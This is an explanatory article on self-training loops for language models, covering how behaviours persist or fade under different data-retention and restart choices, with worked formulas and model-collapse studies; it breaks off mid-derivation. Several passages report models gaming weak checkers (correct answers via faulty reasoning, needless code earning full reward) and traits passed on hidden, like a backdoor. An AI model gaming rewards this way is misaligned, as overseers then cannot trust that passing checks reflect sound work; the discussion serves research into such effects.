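# Should a self-training model remember or forget its earlier behaviour?

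## What a self-training loop keeps from one round to the next

Self-training means training a machine-learning model on outputs produced by the model itself or an earlier version of it. Developers of large language models use it where human-written examples are scarce or expensive. They have the model attempt many tasks, filter the attempts or score them with a reward, train on the result, and repeat the process with the new model. Each round is called a generation. The base model is the fixed model the loop started from, and outside data is any training data the loop did not produce, such as human text.

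Whoever runs the loop has to decide whether old outputs stay in the training set, and whether each generation continues from the last generation's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) or restarts from the base model. These choices affect how long early behaviours last, including useful skills, habits of refusing dangerous requests, and faults.

### A loop and a bad habit

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described a loop that many later ones copy. A language model, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, is given a question and about ten worked examples, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A program keeps the solution if the answer matches the known one. If the model fails, it tries again with the correct answer as a hint, which is left out of the training example. Zelikman and colleagues trained on everything the program kept, used the new model to write the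 next batch, and repeated this until accuracy levelled off. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

The checker tests only the final answer, so it accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Hints seem to make this worse. In preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) saw substantially more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning when they used hints.

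Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExGRPO*, found such a habit in models they were training on mathematics, which kept adding unnecessary blocks of computer code. On a competition problem about whether two integers are odd or even, a short response reached the right option by sound reasoning. A longer one reached it by unsound reasoning and added invalid Python code as a check, yet earned the same full reward. On questions of medium difficulty, a judge model rated the reasoning sound in 64.7% of solutions without code and 54.5% of solutions with it.

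Some loops have an even weaker checker. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often, so a consistent mistake received the same reward as a correct answer. On one set of problems, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell, as the model learned to give the same answer almost regardless of the question.

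Suppose the needless code first appears in generation one. Whether it is still there in generation ten depends on how training turns text into weights and on what the developer carries forward.

### How outputs change the weights

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in an example text, given the tokens before it. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, it minimises $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. STaR uses this method. If the response contains a code block, the code's tokens become more likely too.

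Reinforcement learning has the model write responses during training and adjusts its weights to increase the expected reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that two algorithms, PPO and GRPO, dominate current practice. GRPO scores each response by comparing its reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same question, then applies that score to every token of the response. So when only the final answer earns reward, an unnecessary code block in a correct solution gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

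Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. It minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model under training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a reference model, $\sigma$ the logistic function, and $\beta$ a setting that controls how far the model may move from the reference. A habit that turns up equally often in preferred and rejected responses gets little push in either direction. One that turns up more often in the preferred responses grows.

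LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is compatible with all of these. It leaves the original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns an addition $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. Everything the model learns this way is stored in $BA$, so a developer can restore the original model by removing $BA$, provided that nobody has merged it into $W$.

### Where the habit can survive

After generation one, the code habit exists in the stored solutions and in the weights trained on them. It may also exist in written memory, the notes or instructions that the model reads at run time. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) distinguish loops that retrain a model from methods in which the model reflects on its outputs and adjusts later ones without changing its parameters. If a developer saves such reflections and passes them to the next generation, a note such as "check the answer with code" is passed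 on too, regardless of any changes to the training data and the weights.

Deleting the old solutions clears the store and nothing else. Write $M_0$ for the base model, $M_t$ for the model after generation $t$, and $D_t$ for the accepted outputs on which generation $t$ trains, which $M_{t-1}$ wrote. In a loop that continues and uses only the newest data,

$$M_t = \mathrm{Train}(M_{t-1}, D_t).$$

Even if the developer deletes $D_1$ as soon as $M_1$ is trained, $M_2$ still starts from the weights of $M_1$. Deleting $D_1$ therefore doesn't remove a habit that $M_1$ learned from it, though later training may overwrite that habit.

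In a loop that restarts from the base model each round, $M_t = \mathrm{Train}(M_0, D_t)$, so the weights of $M_1$ are not carried into $M_2$. But $M_1$ generated $D_2$, the data used to train $M_2$. If its solutions contained needless code and the checker accepted them, training on $D_2$ passes the habit to a fresh copy of the base model. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran loops of this kind in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, passing only the generated dataset from one generation to the next. With enough data, a trait stayed roughly steady for 20 rounds.

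### The grid of design choices

A loop can keep only the newest outputs, keep a window of outputs from the last few generations, accumulate all outputs, or keep an archive and select which outputs to train on again. Each of these rules can be combined with either restarting or continuing.

STaR trains only on the current round's samples, and Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original model each round to avoid overfitting. ReST-EM, by Singh and colleagues, also fine-tunes the base model each round on only that round's filtered samples. Its predecessor, ReST, continued from the previous iteration's model. Singh and colleagues found that restarting gave comparable results on the training task and much better transfer to other tasks.

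A loop that restarts from the base model each round can still keep data from earlier rounds. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) retrains its theorem prover from the base model every round, using a growing collection of proofs that the proof checker Lean has accepted. Up to the third version of its chat models, *Llama 2* (2023) trained each version from the base model, using only samples from the version just before. The third version was worse than earlier ones at composing rhyming lines, and from then on the training data also included the best samples from all earlier versions. The paper reports that this fixed the problem but gives no figures.

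Iterative preference training usually starts each round from the previous round's weights. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) does this, training each model on pairs of solutions generated by the one before, with a correct solution as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser. For grade-school mathematics, the winners also include human-written solutions, so this loop takes in some outside data. Over four rounds, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model went from 55.6% to 81.6% on that test. Doubling the data in a single round gave 74.8%, while two rounds gave 78.0%, and Pang and colleagues attribute the difference to updating the model. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the inherited weights, since the second round also used data generated by a better model. The reference model in the DPO formula is the previous round's model, so the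 formula does not directly pull the new model back towards the base model. Outside language, *GenLPO* (2026) runs four preference rounds on models that simulate driving scenes, with each round continuing from the preceding checkpoint.

On-policy reinforcement learning is an extreme case of the same combination of discarded data and retained weights. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) calls an update on-policy when the model being trained is the same one that wrote the responses. Each generation is then a single batch. In standard practice, as Zhan and colleagues describe it, the responses are often used for one update and then discarded. Hardly any method keeps its data for less time, but the weights carry the effect of every update into the next.

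Window rules are familiar from game-playing systems. The program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) learns from a store of positions from its own games, and once the store is full, new positions replace the oldest. The store's capacity starts at 600,000 positions so that the weakest early play is removed quickly, then grows towards 20 million to provide more variety.

Zhan and colleagues' ExGRPO stores successful solutions, drops questions the model now always solves, and, for each question it chooses, replays the stored solution the current model is least uncertain about. They wanted to avoid what they call a snowball effect, where repeatedly replaying flawed solutions entrenches their flaws. They found that code blocks appeared disproportionately in high-uncertainty solutions.

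| Data rule | Restart from the base model | Continue from the last weights |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | STaR (Zelikman and colleagues); ReST-EM (Singh and colleagues); *Llama 2* chat models up to version 3 | Iterative preference training (Pang and colleagues); on-policy reinforcement learning |
| Window | – | *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* |
| Accumulate | *Goedel-Prover* | – |
| Select | Later *Llama 2* chat models | ExGRPO (Zhan and colleagues) |

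A method's name doesn't reliably show where it belongs in the grid. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes its loop for shortening proofs as STaR-like, but the loop continues from the previous round's weights, whereas STaR restarts from the original ones. It also uses the shortened proofs as the next round's problems, so old outputs are kept as prompts. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) sorts STaR's descendants into "resetting" and "accumulating" methods, where "accumulating" refers to the weights, not the data.

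The code habit has the fewest ways to persist under discard and restart, because each generation must produce it again and the checker must accept it. Under accumulate and continue, the original examples and the weights trained on them both preserve it. But useful skills also persist in these ways. Discarding data can contribute to model collapse, in which models that train repeatedly on generated text degrade, and continuing risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it trains on new data.

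### Measuring persistence

A trait is a behavioural tendency that an evaluator can score. Its persistence is how long it stays measurable after the training that produced it has ended. The simplest measure of persistence is the trait rate by generation, which is the share of each generation's responses that show the trait when every generation gets the same prompts.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tracked a preference for owls through successive generations of a model. They trained copies of a seven-billion-parameter model to prefer owls, had them write number sequences, and threw out every response that contained anything but digits, spaces and punctuation. They then used LoRA to train a fresh copy of the base model on the remaining sequences. That copy wrote the sequences used to train the next one, and so on up to generation ten. The transfer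 of a trait through unrelated data is called subliminal learning. Across three such chains, 55.6% of answers to animal questions named an owl at generation one, and 21.1% did at generation ten. The base model never named one in 300 answers.

Traits that come in degrees can be measured with a judge's score instead of a count. Roe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate each response from 1 to 100 and subtracted the average score of the first model with the trait. They call a trait amplified only if the difference reaches 15 points at some generation from the fourth onwards, which keeps ordinary noise from being mistaken for amplification.

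A half-life is the number of generations the rate takes to halve. If a constant fraction $\rho$ of the rate survives each round, the half-life is $\ln 2 / (-\ln \rho)$. Vo and colleagues report an average $\rho$ for owl answers of 0.86 between generations one and five and 0.93 between five and ten, which give half-lives of about 4.6 and 9.6 generations. The fading slowed, which a single half-life for the whole chain would not show.

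Brief retraining can reveal lasting effects of a trait that don't show up in how often the model displays it. The evaluator takes a model that now displays the trait less often, trains it briefly on examples of the trait, and gives the same training to a model that never had it. If the trait returns much faster in the first model than it appears in the second, the first model has kept some effect of its earlier training.

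A rate measured at only one point in training can mislead. During one reinforcement-learning run in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the model solved 76.7% of a set of competition problems at one checkpoint or more, but only 30% at the end. Someone who tested only the final model would conclude that it had never learned to solve many of those problems. A small sample can also mislead. Vo and colleagues calculate that finding no owls in 300 answers is still consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%, and finding none in 60 is consistent with a rate of several per cent.

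The choice of prompt can matter more than either. Vo and colleagues trained every generation under the model's default system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. With that prompt, the three generation-ten models named an owl in 12, 11 and 15 of 60 answers. With an empty prompt, the same models never named one. A backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input, produces the same kind of gap. The trait had not been erased, however. A probe of the models' internal activations still registered a shift in the direction of the owl-trained models on every question. When the researchers added the generation-ten models' shift to the base model, it named owls in 18.9% of answers at the strongest setting, again with the empty prompt. But building the probe requires the original owl-trained models, so an evaluator who does not know which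 trait to look for cannot use it.

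## How fast a behaviour fades when old outputs are kept or discarded

A simple calculation isolates the effect of keeping or discarding old outputs. Suppose every generation restarts from the base model, so that only text passes from one generation to the next, and each trained model shows a trait, such as the needless code block, exactly as often as the trait appears in its training set. The model then writes $M$ outputs, which replace the old training set if old outputs are discarded and are added to it if they are kept.

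The percentages and half-lives calculated from these assumptions are illustrations, not measurements of real loops. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) describes a more general case where each training set mixes original data, the outputs of every earlier generation and the newest outputs in any proportions. Discarding old outputs, keeping a window of recent ones and accumulating all of them each set those proportions differently.

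### Chance alone

With no outside data and a filter that treats all outputs alike, the expected share of outputs with a given trait stays constant under every data rule. If 10% of the training set has the trait, the model produces it 10% of the time, so the expected share in the next batch is also 10%. The actual share varies because each batch is a finite sample.

When old outputs are discarded, the number of outputs with the trait in the next batch of $M$ outputs follows a binomial distribution. If the current share is $p_t$, the next share has mean $p_t$ and variance $p_t(1-p_t)/M$. Riis (2026) proves in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that for single words this is exactly the Wright-Fisher process, a model from population genetics in which gene variants spread or vanish by chance. The same formulas apply to whole outputs.

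Nothing pulls the share back after a chance rise or fall, so it eventually reaches 0 or 1. It then stays there, since a model trained on no examples of the trait never produces it. The expected final share equals the starting share, so the probability of ending at 1 also equals the starting share. A neutral trait that begins in 10% of outputs therefore has a 10% chance of taking over and a 90% chance of dying out. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applies the same reasoning to language models trained on their own text, where the loss of a rare word is irreversible.

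With large batches this takes a long time. In the simulations in *Population genetics* (2024), some populations of 100 became uniform during the run, while the larger ones did not. A standard approximation puts the average time to reach 0 or 1 at

$$-2M\left[p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

generations. For a 10% trait and batches of 1,000, that is about 650 generations. After ten generations the share has typically moved by only about three percentage points.

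Rare traits are much more likely to be missing from a batch by chance. A trait that appears in a share $p$ of outputs is absent from a batch of $M$ outputs with probability $(1-p)^M$. For a 1% trait, this probability is 37% when the batch has 100 outputs and about 0.004% when it has 1,000.

When old outputs are kept, the process becomes a Pólya urn. In the classic version, someone draws a ball at random from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour. Early draws can change the mixture a lot, but each later draw matters less because the urn holds more balls. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, analyse a loop that adds its outputs to a growing dataset. When the dataset has $k$ items, adding one moves the recorded shares by only $1/(k+1)$ of the gap between the new item and the current shares. They prove that if the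 model samples without bias and its training errors average out, the shares drift only a finite amount from their starting values, and a larger initial dataset makes the drift smaller.

If every batch has $M$ outputs, growing the pool from $k$ to $k+1$ batches adds a variance of about $p(1-p)/\left(M(k+1)^2\right)$ to the share $p$ of outputs that show a trait. Over an endless run that starts with one batch, these additions sum to about $0.64\,p(1-p)/M$. The same series underlies the bound of $\pi^2/6$ on the growth of error in Dey and Donoho (2024), *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*. With batches of 1,000, a trait that starts at 10% typically ends up within about 0.8 percentage points of 10%, whereas if old outputs were discarded it would disappear or spread to every output.

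### Adding outside data

Now let 10% of every new batch be outside data that never shows the trait, with the model writing the other 90%. Under discarding, each generation keeps nine tenths of the previous share:

$$p_t = 0.9^t\,p_0.$$

The half-life is $\ln 2/(-\ln 0.9)$, or about 7 generations.

With a window of three generations, the model trains on the last three batches in equal parts. If $b_t$ is the trait share of batch $t$, then

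$$b_{t+1} = 0.9 \times \frac{b_t + b_{t-1} + b_{t-2}}{3}.$$

In the long run, each share is about $x$ times the one before, where $x^3 = 0.3(x^2+x+1)$. This gives $x \approx 0.949$, so the share falls by about 5% per generation and halves about every 13 generations.

Under accumulation, let $s_n$ be the trait share of a pool of $n$ batches. The model reproduces that share in nine tenths of the next batch, so

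$$s_{n+1} = \frac{n s_n + 0.9 s_n}{n+1} = s_n\left(1 - \frac{0.1}{n+1}\right).$$

The proportional loss shrinks as the pool grows. When the pool goes from 1 batch to 2, the share falls by 5%, and when it goes from 99 to 100, the share falls by 0.1%. Multiplying the factors gives $s_n \approx 1.04\,s_1 n^{-0.1}$ for a large pool. The share halves after about 1,500 generations. Halving it again requires a pool about $2^{10}$ (1,024) times larger, which it reaches at roughly generation 1.5 million.

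| Data rule | Share left after 10 generations | Share left after 100 generations | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 35% | 0.003% | about 7 generations |
| Three-generation window | 60% | 0.5% | about 13 generations |
| Accumulate | 81% | 66% | about 1,500 generations, then ever longer |

The middle columns give the trait's share as a percentage of its starting value, for a loop that begins with a single batch.

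If a store of fixed size replaces old text at random, a behaviour fades at a rate between those of the window and full accumulation. In Riis's equations, a new batch replaces a fraction $\alpha$ of the text each generation. If $\alpha$ is 10% and a tenth of the new batch is outside data without the behaviour, the share of text showing the behaviour falls by 1% of its current value each generation and halves in about 69 generations.

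When the trait arrives also matters. A trait that fills the hundredth batch of an accumulating loop makes up only 1% of the pool, while one that fills the first batch starts at 100%. But a share established in a large pool changes very slowly. If the developer waits until the pool holds ten batches before adding outside data, the pool has to grow past 10,000 batches before the trait's share halves.

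When old outputs are kept, a behaviour fades slowly even if a filter catches every new instance of it. Suppose the developer notices the code habit and rejects every new output that contains it. The next training set is clean if old outputs are discarded, but if they are kept, the share of examples with the habit halves only when the pool has doubled in size. A pool of 100 batches would therefore need another 100 clean ones. Deleting the old examples of the habit would be much quicker, provided the developer can identify them.

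Outside data have this effect only if they keep arriving. A single injection lowers the expected share once, and the share then stays at its new level. If a fraction $q$ of the outside data has the trait, the expected share moves towards $q$ instead of zero, at the same speed. A developer who wants the model to keep refusing dangerous requests could therefore include refusals in the outside data, and the same mechanism that removes the code habit would preserve the refusals.

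### A filter with a preference

So far the filter has been neutral. Suppose instead that it accepts 60% of solutions with the code block and 50% of those without it. Among the accepted outputs, the odds of the trait, $p/(1-p)$, are then 1.2 times what they were before filtering. Under discarding and without outside data, this happens every generation:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = 1.2^t\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

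A trait that begins at 1% has odds of 1 to 99. It reaches half of all outputs when $1.2^t = 99$, which takes about 25 generations, and 99% after about 50. Such a small bias in the checker could easily go unnoticed, because it changes a rare trait's share by only a fraction of a percentage point per generation.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) derive this kind of growth for loops in which people choose among a model's outputs. A user sees $K$ samples and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the reward of sample $x$. The next model trains only on the picks. In the limit of large $K$, each round multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales the total to one, so the odds between two outputs change by the same factor every round. They show that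 $t$ such rounds are equivalent to maximising the reward with a penalty of weight $1/t$ for moving away from the initial model. The expected reward rises to the highest reward of any output the first model could produce, and the outputs vary less in whatever the reward measures.

The trait spreads more slowly when the user has fewer outputs to choose from. If the user chooses between two outputs and gives one with the trait 1.2 times the weight of one without it, the trait's odds rise by only about 9% per generation, and a trait found in 1% of outputs takes about 52 generations to reach half of them. A rare trait can also disappear by chance. Under the original filter, a trait that starts in one output in a batch of 100 still dies out about seven times in ten.

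Accumulation slows the growth far more than it slows the decline. If the filter favours the trait by 1.2 in new batches and the developer leaves the old pool alone, the share $s$ changes according to

$$s_{n+1} = s_n + \frac{1}{n+1}\left(\frac{1.2\,s_n}{1+0.2\,s_n} - s_n\right).$$

While the trait is rare, its share grows roughly as $n^{0.2}$. Starting from one batch, the share takes about 30 billion generations to rise from 1% to 50%. No real loop runs that long, so in practice the filter's bias barely builds up. This is true only if the developer leaves the old pool alone. Resampling the entire pool with the same preference every round would again raise the odds by a factor of 1.2 per generation.

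Keeping old data therefore slows both the removal and the growth of a behaviour. This helps a developer whose early batches are clean but whose filter might have an unknown bias. If the early batches contain a fault, discarding them is better because the fault fades faster.

Enough outside data can stop a filter's bias from taking over. With discarding, the 1.2 filter and 10% trait-free outside data, a rare trait still grows by a factor of $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$ per generation. It levels off at 40% of the training set, where dilution by the outside data cancels the filter's effect. Accumulation leads to the same 40%, but far later. To drive the trait out, outside data must exceed one sixth of each batch, even though 10% is enough to halve a neutral trait every seven generations.

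The filter's preference may change as the loop runs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose tastes drift towards whatever the current model produces. If the loop trains only on outputs these users select, an output that starts with a large enough lead in both the model and the users' preferences eventually dominates completely. This need not be the output with the highest reward, which would dominate in the end if preferences were fixed. Users who see more code, for example, might come to expect it, which would raise the code habit's factor of 1.2.

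Wei and colleagues prove that with enough data from a fixed outside source, which they call reference data, the loop has a single equilibrium that it reaches from any starting point. Under their sensitivity bound, this guarantee requires synthetic data to make up less than about a sixth of the training mix, even when users' preferences are very weak. This is a sufficient condition, so a loop with less reference data might still settle.

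Sampling settings can introduce a bias even without a filter. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its likelier outputs, and values below 1 make common outputs more common. In Marchi and colleagues' setting, temperature $T$ raises the odds between two outputs to the power $1/T$. At a temperature of 0.8, a trait with a 10% share would appear in about 6% of the next outputs and, if old outputs are discarded, about 3% of the ones after that. Real language models apply temperature to each token, so the effect on a whole behaviour is less predictable. Marchi and colleagues prove that any temperature other than 1 eventually ruins the distribution, even when old outputs are kept. Low temperatures leave a few outputs dominant, and high ones spread probability evenly over the outputs that survive.

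### The pull of the base model

The calculation assumes that a restarted model copies its training data perfectly. Real models begin with tendencies of their own, and each restart brings back the same ones. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out the consequences for human language in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. They considered a chain in which each person learns a language from sentences produced by the previous learner and then produces sentences for the next.

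Each learner in their model has the same prior, a probability $P(h)$ for every possible language $h$ before hearing any data. On hearing data $d$, the learner calculates

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)},$$

picks a language at random according to these updated probabilities, and uses it to generate the next learner's data. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain goes on, the probability that a learner speaks a language converges to that language's prior probability. What the first learner heard stops mattering.

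The core of the proof is short. Suppose one learner's language is distributed according to the prior. The data that learner produces then have the distribution $P(d) = \sum_h P(d \mid h)P(h)$. The probability that the next learner picks language $i$ is

$$\sum_d P(i \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid i)\,P(i) = P(i),$$

because the probabilities of all possible data under language $i$ add up to one. So once the chain has reached the prior, it stays there. It gets there from any starting point as long as learners can, through noise or ambiguous data, end up moving between any two languages. Griffiths and Kalish explain the result intuitively: the first data are a single piece of information, whereas the prior acts again at every step.

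They illustrate this with two languages, A and B, that use a word for different sets of objects. Language A has a prior probability of 60%, the languages agree on half of what speakers talk about, and speakers make errors 5% of the time. Each learner sees one example. If the initial speaker uses B, the formulas give the first learner a 36% chance of picking A, the third learner 56% and the fifth 59%.

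That chain converges quickly because each learner has so little evidence. A variant of the share calculation shows what happens with more. Suppose the base model's tendencies count as much as $c$ imaginary examples, of which a fraction $m$ have the trait. After training on $M$ real examples with trait share $p_t$, the expected share is

$$\frac{c\,m + M p_t}{c + M}.$$

This is the same formula as for outside data. A restart has the same effect as mixing the base model's own habits into every batch at a rate of $c/(c+M)$. If the base model never shows the trait and has as much influence as 100 examples ($c = 100$), the trait's half-life is about 7 generations with batches of $M = 900$ and about 70 with batches of $M = 10{,}000$. This agrees with the restarting loops of Roe and colleagues, where traits held steadier when each generation trained on more examples. *Words as alleles* (Reali and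 Griffiths, 2010) is a precedent for linking the two halves of this calculation. It shows that Bayesian learners passing on the frequencies of word forms are equivalent to the Wright-Fisher process.

Accumulation removes nearly all of this pull. With $c = 100$ and batches of 900 again, the first model shows the trait at 90% of the rate in the first batch, because the base model's tendencies pull it down once. Every later model trains on the original batch plus outputs that already reflect that pull, so the expected rate stays at 90% indefinitely. Restarting therefore wears a trait away if old outputs are discarded, but barely weakens it if they are all kept.

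How far the theorem applies to language models is uncertain. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) built a training loop based on the comparison. They fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models, starting again from the base version in every generation so that each "learner" would have the same prior. They call the correspondence structural and do not claim that fine-tuning is mathematically the same as Bayesian inference. Each generation receives 50,000 passages from the previous one, far more than in experiments with people, and they expect this to slow the pull without eliminating it.

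A prior also includes more than the base model's current behaviour. Griffiths and Kalish recommend thinking of it as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. A base model might never write needless code when asked a mathematics question, yet pick up the habit from a few examples because it saw so much code in its original training. Restarting from the base model would do little to remove that habit. A trait that conflicts with most of what the base model learned should fade faster.

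The result also depends on how learners choose. If they always take the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling, the outcome depends on noise and on how much the languages overlap. In the two-language example, the favoured language has a prior of only 60%, but its calculated long-run share with such learners is about 95%. A mild tendency in the base model could become a strong one in the same way. Dediu (2009) found that in populations more complex than one teacher and one pupil, the difference between the two kinds of learner disappears and both behave more like samplers. Fine-tuning matches neither kind of learner exactly, so the theorem is a more reliable guide to the direction of the pull than to its strength.

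### Where the calculation breaks down

Many loops produce more data each generation, and larger batches have opposite effects depending on whether old data is kept or discarded. When each new batch is as large as the existing pool, accumulation no longer protects old data. With 10% outside data in every batch, the trait's share falls by 5% per generation and halves in about 13 or 14 generations, instead of the 1,500 it takes when batches stay the same size. Traits also grow faster, and the 1.2 filter takes a trait from 1% to half of the pool in about 49 generations instead of 30 billion.

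In a loop that discards and restarts, larger batches help a trait survive because they outweigh the base model's tendencies. If the batch starts at 900 examples and doubles every generation, with the base model's pull again worth 100 examples, about 81% of the trait's initial share remains however long the loop runs. Chazelle and Wang (2016) prove a related result in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*. Lengthening the training sessions slightly but steadily is enough to keep a chain of learners from losing a language.

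When training continues from the last weights, text is no longer the only thing passed on. In the simplest case, the weights act like extra stored data. If training moves a model's trait rate only halfway from its previous value to the rate in the new batch, a loop that discards its data and adds 10% outside data has a half-life of about 13 or 14 generations instead of 7. But training does not always move a model towards the rate in its data. Roe and colleagues ran preference training in which the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, so every round could reinforce anything that distinguished the two. Traits often grew to an extreme when the weights carried over, but mostly did not grow with restarts.

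The calculation also requires counting the examples that have the trait. The number sequences of Vo and colleagues never visibly mentioned owls, so the calculation implies that the preference for owls should have vanished in one generation, but it did not. Filtering out mentions of owls would remove nothing. Outside data might still weaken whatever signal the numbers carry, but we cannot use the half-lives above to predict how quickly.

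## Why discarding all old data degrades a model

Discarding old outputs lets faults fade quickly, but useful behaviour can fade with them. When each model learns only from text that the previous one wrote, rare words and constructions disappear, and later models get worse at predicting human writing. Researchers call this model collapse, and it is the strongest reason to keep old data.

### What counts as collapse

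Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers on the subject. Some concern the error on real data, which may rise slightly, sharply or without limit. Others concern the outputs, which may lose variety, lose rare cases, blend distinct types together or include things that would never appear in the original data. One defines collapse as extra training data helping less than it should.

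A self-training loop can collapse by one definition but not by another. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on its own text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The error stayed bounded, but later models wrote text that the first model would never have produced.

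Alemohammad and colleagues found that an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but another team looked at the same graph and said the model had avoided collapse because the error had levelled off.

Average error can be a poor guide for a developer who cares about a particular behaviour. A rare behaviour contributes little to the average, so the model can lose it while the average barely changes.

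### The keep-everything experiment

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, by the second team, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), introduced the claim that keeping all the data prevents collapse. The team trained small language models with GPT-2 and Llama 2 designs and 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each trained model then wrote a new collection of the same size. The next model started from fresh random weights and trained either on the new collection alone or on the original stories and every collection generated so far.

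The table gives the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better. The last column is for a control described below.

| Model | First model | Fourth model, all data kept | Fourth model, newest data only | Fourth model, newest data only, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| GPT-2, 9 million, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
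| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 125 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

When trained on only the newest data, the GPT-2 model reached a loss of 2.91 by the tenth generation, roughly tripling its perplexity from 6 to 18. By the eighth generation, the largest model was writing phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1 raised the loss at generation ten to 9.85. When all the data stayed in the training pool, the low temperature did almost no harm over four generations.

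By the fourth generation the pool is four times as large as a single collection, so its size alone might explain the advantage of keeping old data. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues had the latest model write a collection as large as the whole pool and trained the next model on that. The loss still rose, to 2.18. The extra size accounted for about a third of the gap between discarding and keeping old data, and the rest came from which texts were in the set.

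The experiment doesn't show how much the older synthetic stories helped, because the pool always contained the original stories too. Most of the models made only one pass through their data, so a larger pool also meant more training steps. The later models' small improvement over the first model may have come from those extra steps rather than from anything they learned from the synthetic text.

Results outside language were similar but less clear-cut. When the data accumulated, the error of a model that generates the shapes of molecules stayed roughly flat over eight generations. The error of a model that generates faces still rose slowly, and glasses and other accessories became rare in its images. That model could still reproduce glasses accurately when given a photograph of someone wearing them, so it had kept the ability but seldom used it. Similarly, the owl preference studied by Vo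 and colleagues survived in models that no longer expressed it.

### Why the error grows or stays bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference using linear regression, extending an earlier analysis by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and its label is $y = x \cdot w^* + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates the true weights $w^*$ from $T$ labelled examples. It then labels the same inputs, with new noise of the same variance, and the next model learns from those labels.

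Let $X$ be the matrix of inputs and $E_i$ the noise in batch $i$. Fitting a single batch by least squares means multiplying its labels by $A = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$. Since $AX$ is the identity matrix, the first model is

$$w_1 = w^* + A E_1.$$

The labels in batch $n$ are $Xw_{n-1} + E_n$, so fitting that batch alone gives $w_{n-1} + AE_n$.

If the developer discards the older batches, this fit is the next model. Each generation therefore inherits every earlier error in full and adds its own:

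$$w_n = w^* + A(E_1 + E_2 + \dots + E_n).$$

The noise terms are independent and average zero, so their expected squared errors add. For independent inputs with unit variance and $T \ge d+2$, each term contributes $e_1 = \sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$, so the total error after $n$ generations is $n e_1$.

If the developer keeps all the batches, the fit to the whole pool is the average of the fits to the separate batches, because every batch has the same inputs. The first $n-1$ fits average to $w_{n-1}$, and the newest is $w_{n-1} + AE_n$. So

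$$w_n = \frac{(n-1)w_{n-1} + w_{n-1} + AE_n}{n} = w_{n-1} + \frac{AE_n}{n}.$$

Applying this repeatedly gives

$$w_n = w^* + A\left(E_1 + \frac{E_2}{2} + \frac{E_3}{3} + \dots + \frac{E_n}{n}\right).$$

Squaring turns the factor $1/i$ into $1/i^2$, so the expected error is

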